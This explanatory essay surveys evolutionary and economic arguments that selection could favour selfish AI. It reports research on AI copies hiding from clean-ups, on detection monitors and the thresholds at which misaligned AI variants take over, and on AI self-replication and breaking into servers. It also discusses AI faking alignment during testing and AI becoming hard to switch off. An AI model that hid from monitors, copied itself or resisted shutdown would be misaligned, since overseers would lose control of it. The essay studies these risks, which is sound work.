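Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to favour selfish systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues roughly as follows:

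1. Competition pushes companies and countries to give AI systems more power and less supervision.
2. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so the kinds that spread best become the most common.
3. Selfish species usually have an advantage over species that make sacrifices for others.
4. The most successful AI systems will therefore tend to pursue their own interests with little regard for people.
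5. If they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

Hendrycks (2023) gives a shorter version in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, imagining a chief executive whose AI assistant begins by drafting emails. It does well, so she lets it manage her inbox, then make purchases, then plan products. Companies that control their AI more tightly fall behind. Eventually she is chief executive mostly in name.

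His best real example is the software that recommends videos and posts. Platforms kept the versions that raised screen time and dropped the others. This selection was enough to make the software addictive, whether or not anyone intended it.

Animals help their relatives, who carry many of the same genes, and partners who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either exception to selfishness would protect people from very advanced AI, because people aren't its relatives and may have little to offer it in return.

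He also expects selection for self-preservation. Once an AI helps to run a power grid, it is hard to switch off, so people will tend to keep the systems they find hardest to do without. This selection can happen even if the AI doesn't resist being switched off.

The argument's weak point is its broad use of the word "selfish". Hendrycks applies it to an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless, whatever the AI intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also applies it to an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand. By this standard, tractors were selfish too, because they spread at the expense of horses. Markets plausibly favour selfishness in this broad sense, but it doesn't follow that they favour systems that seek power over people, and the fear of losing control depends mostly on such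 systems.

The same reasoning can apply to whole countries. The Scientific American opinion piece *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two hypothetical states run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state focuses on making its people happy. The other spends less on people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger and might eventually take over the first or get rid of its own people.

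How much stronger the harsher state grows depends on how much looking after people slows the kinder one's growth. If it reduced growth from 5 to 4 per cent a year, the harsher state would be 2.6 times as large as the kinder one after a century, starting from the same size. Denmark survives next to Germany, whose economy is larger by a much wider margin. Competition would eliminate the kinder state only if the harsher one also wanted its territory and could take it without unacceptable losses.

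### AI that can evolve

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a more detailed case in *Evolvable AI* in April 2026. The paper discusses AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting the goals.

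Evolving AI could harm people without being more intelligent than they are. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the behaviour of far more intelligent mammals. It adds that people and AI share resources, so an efficient self-copying AI would eventually divert some that people need to survive.

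Selection need not eventually favour AI systems that keep resources from people, because different resources may limit the two populations. An AI that spread through spare computers would run short of computers long before it needed farmland. It would threaten the food supply only if it could also get more computers built.

Müller and his co-authors make a stronger argument when they warn that imperfect control selects for AI systems that can escape it. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in much the same way. Suppose 1,000 unwanted copies of an AI are running, and ten of them are slightly better at hiding. A clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the ten. About ten ordinary copies and five good hiders remain, so good hiders have risen from 1 per cent of the population to a third. If the survivors multiply and a second clean-up removes the same proportions,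 good hiders make up 96 per cent of what is left.

The biologists expect AI to evolve faster than bacteria, because it can pass on what it has learned and can improve by design instead of relying on chance mutations. They conclude that people must keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

### Dogs, not wolves

Breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but it can produce very tame animals. Boudry and Friederich made this objection to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). Dogs vary, inherit their temperament and leave different numbers of puppies. A dog that attacks people is often killed or kept from breeding, so many breeds have become gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich accept that selection acts on AI but argue that Hendrycks's conclusion requires blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses which variants spread.

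So far, people have chosen which AI systems to build. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models and reproduced, and OpenAI could reject any version that seemed deceitful or power-seeking. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch or copy a good idea from another lineage, while evolution in nature mostly proceeds by small changes within separate lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich think that the more a system's traits result from planning and borrowing, the less natural selection explains them.

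They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. Armies could breed AI for killing, as some people breed dogs for fighting. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI would be a grave danger if it "went feral", meaning it reproduced without human supervision and competed for computing time and money.

A clever AI might realise what its developers are looking for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what selection was supposed to explain. That is a fair answer to an argument about evolution, but deception remains a risk, since an AI could have acquired a selfish motive in training for some other reason and would still pass its developers' tests.

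Breeders can also miss a trait that the AI isn't hiding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that people judge complex AI by how it behaves, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. An AI that does something disastrous once in a million tasks has a 99 per cent chance of passing a test of 10,000 tasks. If it then performs a billion tasks a day, it will fail about a thousand times daily.

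People also want different traits in AI than in animals. Farmers bred sheep for wool and cows for milk, and neither trait makes an animal harder to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive them or escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control. But he and Friederich also observe that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. An AI that can run a business needs some idea of both, so chess programs are weak evidence about how hard it would be to control.

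### Other people's breeding

People other than developers also select AI systems. *Evolvable AI*, as Boudry quotes it, argues that later stages of selection can undo a developer's efforts. Even if a company selects for docility, platforms may select for systems that hold attention or get past filters, criminals for systems that are good at attacking, and markets for whichever company releases its product first. For models that anyone can download and modify, thousands of people do the selecting.

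Boudry responds that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops without any central plan, and dog owners with different tastes produced very different breeds. He therefore thinks varied selection makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. If someone breeds an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from a human motive, as with cigarettes.

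He is right that this is not blind evolution, but people can lose resources even to a population that somebody breeds and controls. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of mammals on Earth. Farmers decide which cattle reproduce, and they benefit from the cattle's docility. That docility has not protected wild animals, which cattle have displaced across much of the world because farmers cleared land for them.

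AI could displace people in the same way while remaining completely obedient. A company that wants to cover farmland with solar panels to power a data centre wants an obedient AI that finds the cheapest land, negotiates the purchase and runs the data centre. Buyers will select for AI that treats buyers well, and people with no money have no part in that selection. Domestication therefore protects those who own or control AI systems much more than it protects everyone else.

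### When prices can't tell machines apart

Markets normally discourage waste, because nobody pays much for a machine that produces nothing useful. The economists Ely and Szentes built a model in which markets fail to do this. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of how AI might change markets, summarises the model.

In the model, a machine can make either goods for people or copies of itself. Some machines are mutants that copy themselves faster than one for one, and buyers can't perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. If buyers could, they would pay less for mutants, and manufacturers would stop making them. Because they can't, the price no longer directs resources to the machines that serve people.

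A simplified example shows how a small difference in copying rate could build up. Suppose each ordinary machine makes one new machine a year, each mutant makes 1.2, and 1 per cent of machines are mutants at the start. The number of ordinary machines then doubles every year, while the number of mutants multiplies by 2.2. After about 48 years half of all machines are mutants, and after about 96 years 99 per cent are.

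Ely and Szentes find that mutants take over in every stable equilibrium (a lasting state that the economy returns to after a small disturbance). All economic activity then consists of AI making AI, and human consumption falls to zero. According to the first welfare theorem of economics, perfectly competitive markets don't waste opportunities to make somebody better off without making anyone else worse off. The theorem fails here because buyers don't know what they are buying.

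In the model, humans go extinct without war, theft or any intention by the machines. The closed machine economy that Korinek considers possible could also arise this way, without AI owning property. But this requires the mutants to stay hard to recognise even when they are the majority. A factory owner would soon notice a machine that never made any shoes. An AI whose official job was to design better AI could be useless to consumers for longer before anyone noticed, because any benefit to them was always expected later. Investors could fund such work in good faith for years, but probably not for a century.

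### Catching the variants that share nothing

People may not need to recognise every bad machine if they punish the ones they do find. Mohseni examines this possibility in a model separate from his account of bargaining. It contains two kinds of AI. An aligned variant leaves people a share x_a of its resources, and a misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Each grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ (sigma) of its resources. Misaligned variants spread from small numbers if

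σ · q < x_a

The left-hand side is the expected penalty, and the right-hand side is what a variant saves by leaving people nothing. Mohseni defines penalties broadly, to include a developer retiring a model or customers abandoning it. In these terms, Boudry and Friederich believe the expected penalty for misbehaviour is high, while Hendrycks believes competition will drive it down.

Suppose an aligned variant gives 5% of its resources to people, while a misaligned variant gives nothing but has a 50% chance of being detected and losing 20% of its resources. The misaligned variant keeps 90% on average, compared with 95% for the aligned one, so it grows more slowly and dies out. If it learned to hide better and the chance of detection fell to 20%, it would lose only 4% on average and would spread.

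Developers may want to use AI systems as monitors, since people can't check the work of millions of instances. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors don't report anything. If z is the misaligned share of the AI population, the chance of detection falls from q₀ to q₀·(1 − z), and the aligned variants hold only while z is below

z† = 1 − x_a/(σ · q₀)

With the numbers above, this tipping point is 1 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.5.

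| Misaligned share of the AI population | Chance of detection | Misaligned variant keeps | Aligned variant keeps | Misaligned variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.95 | die out |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.95 | die out |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 | stay level |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.95 | take over |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | take over |

A population at 40 per cent and one at 60 per cent are heading in opposite directions, though they might look much alike from outside. A single faulty update that corrupted most monitors at once could also push the population past the tipping point, even if misaligned variants had been rare. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

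The more resources aligned variants leave to people, the more protection they need against misaligned competitors. If aligned variants left people 0.09 of their resources, the same monitors would be enough only while fewer than 10 per cent of variants were misaligned. If they left a quarter, which people might need, the expected penalty for misalignment would have to exceed 0.25. With a detection chance of 0.5, each detected variant would then have to lose more than half of its resources. If the chance of detection were lower than the share left to people, even taking everything from detected variants would not be enough.

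Selection against a small gift is slow, however. Suppose there are no penalties, the gift is 5 per cent, and a misaligned variant that keeps everything doubles each year. That variant would need about 265 years to grow from 1 per cent of the AI population to 99 per cent, or about 22 years if it doubled every month. People would have time to notice in the first case, and perhaps in the second, provided they could still measure what was happening and change the rules.

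Mohseni also simulated selection among AI systems as they become more capable and less dependent on people. When the mix of variants stayed fixed, people on average fell below their pre-AI standard of living once the systems were about 180 times as capable as at the start, compared with about 7 times under the fastest selection he tried. The exact figures depend on settings he chose for illustration, but slower selection and better monitoring both delayed this point.

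One very generous AI can't make up for others that share too little. Even if every AI system cares about people to some degree, each would rather leave the giving to others, since people benefit either way. The systems that care most give the most and grow the slowest, so their share of the economy shrinks. Mohseni proves that the human share then falls to the level that gives people their old standard of living, or lower.

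All of this assumes that whatever an AI leaves to people does not help it grow. At present it often does, because AI companies grow by selling things that people want. A system that leaves its users better off attracts more of them and earns money for more chips. Similarly, a cherry tree puts sugar into fruit because the birds that eat it spread the seeds. Mohseni's result therefore applies best to a later stage, when AI systems can grow without human customers or workers.

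### One unit instead of two populations

Selection would work differently if people and AI reproduced together. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) argues that growing dependence on each other could turn people and AI into an integrated whole on which selection acts. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, Rainey and Hochberg compare this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cells of plants and animals. The institute calls the idea speculative.

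Close dependence alone doesn't create a new unit of selection. In an earlier article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey distinguishes changes in how information is stored and passed on from the rarer changes that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. To form such a unit, the combination itself has to vary and reproduce, and its offspring have to resemble it. Beavers depend on dams, but each generation builds its own, so a beaver and its dam don't reproduce as a pair.

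People and their AI assistants don't reproduce as pairs today. Most people share the same few models with millions of others and switch when a better one appears. But one can imagine families whose AI has learned from several generations of them and goes with each child who leaves home. An AI that starved its family would leave no descendants, and families with a helpful AI might have more surviving children. Selection among such pairs would favour AI that looked after its people.

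That would be much better for people than Mohseni's misaligned variants, but people might not have much say in the partnership. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that descend from one of those two microbes, have survived for well over a billion years. Mohseni points out that most of their genes moved into the host's nucleus, which put the host in control. He also mentions a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to perform their function. People in a merged unit would be safe from selection only while the AI had no substitute for them. For now, AI is also copied millions of times faster than families have children, so it is hard to see how people and AI could come to reproduce together.

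### Can AI systems copy themselves yet?

The ecosystem scenario requires AI that can reproduce without permission. In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that AI can do this. In a 2025 study, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly instructed to. In a 2026 study, AI systems broke into other computers through security flaws and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that such copying makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

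To persist, a copy of an AI system needs continued access to a computer that can run it. In a large data centre, an eight-chip server costs nearly $100,000 a year in equipment and electricity. A runaway copy of a large model would have to earn that much or steal the computing time without the owner noticing. Smaller models can run on cheaper machines, where they are easier to hide, but they are also less able to keep themselves running. Müller and colleagues offer evidence of copying, but not of any system covering its own costs for long.

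A runaway population also grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one other that survives long enough to copy itself. If each makes three and defenders remove 70 per cent of them before they can do so, an average of 0.9 remain and the population dies out. If defenders remove only 60 per cent, 1.2 remain and the population grows almost fortyfold in 20 rounds. A modest improvement in hiding or in defence could therefore determine whether the population grows or dies out.

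Researchers could try to measure this number. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and an open ecosystem until somebody defines measurable thresholds for it. They suggest that existing safety checks also assess a system's ability to evolve. Some methods of AI development already need such an assessment. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, repeatedly modifies coding agents and keeps the promising versions. The biologists and Steels regard it as a step towards an open ecosystem, but Boudry calls it breeding because people choose the coding tests that determine which versions reproduce.

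Boudry expects AI to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose, but he doesn't expect this to end the world. Computer viruses have adapted to antivirus software for decades without causing a global catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. As an exception, he mentions the many large animals that humans wiped out in the late Pleistocene. But he argues that those animals had no defenders of comparable intelligence, whereas people would have tame AI on their side. His argument is reasonable as long as the tame systems are at least as numerous and capable as the feral ones and their owners want to protect everybody.

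Feral AI would also need people to make new chips. If runaway copies took so much computing and electricity that chip factories closed, they would eventually have no machines left to run on. Being able to break into a server is hardly evidence that an AI could operate the mines, factories and power stations it would need to outlast us.
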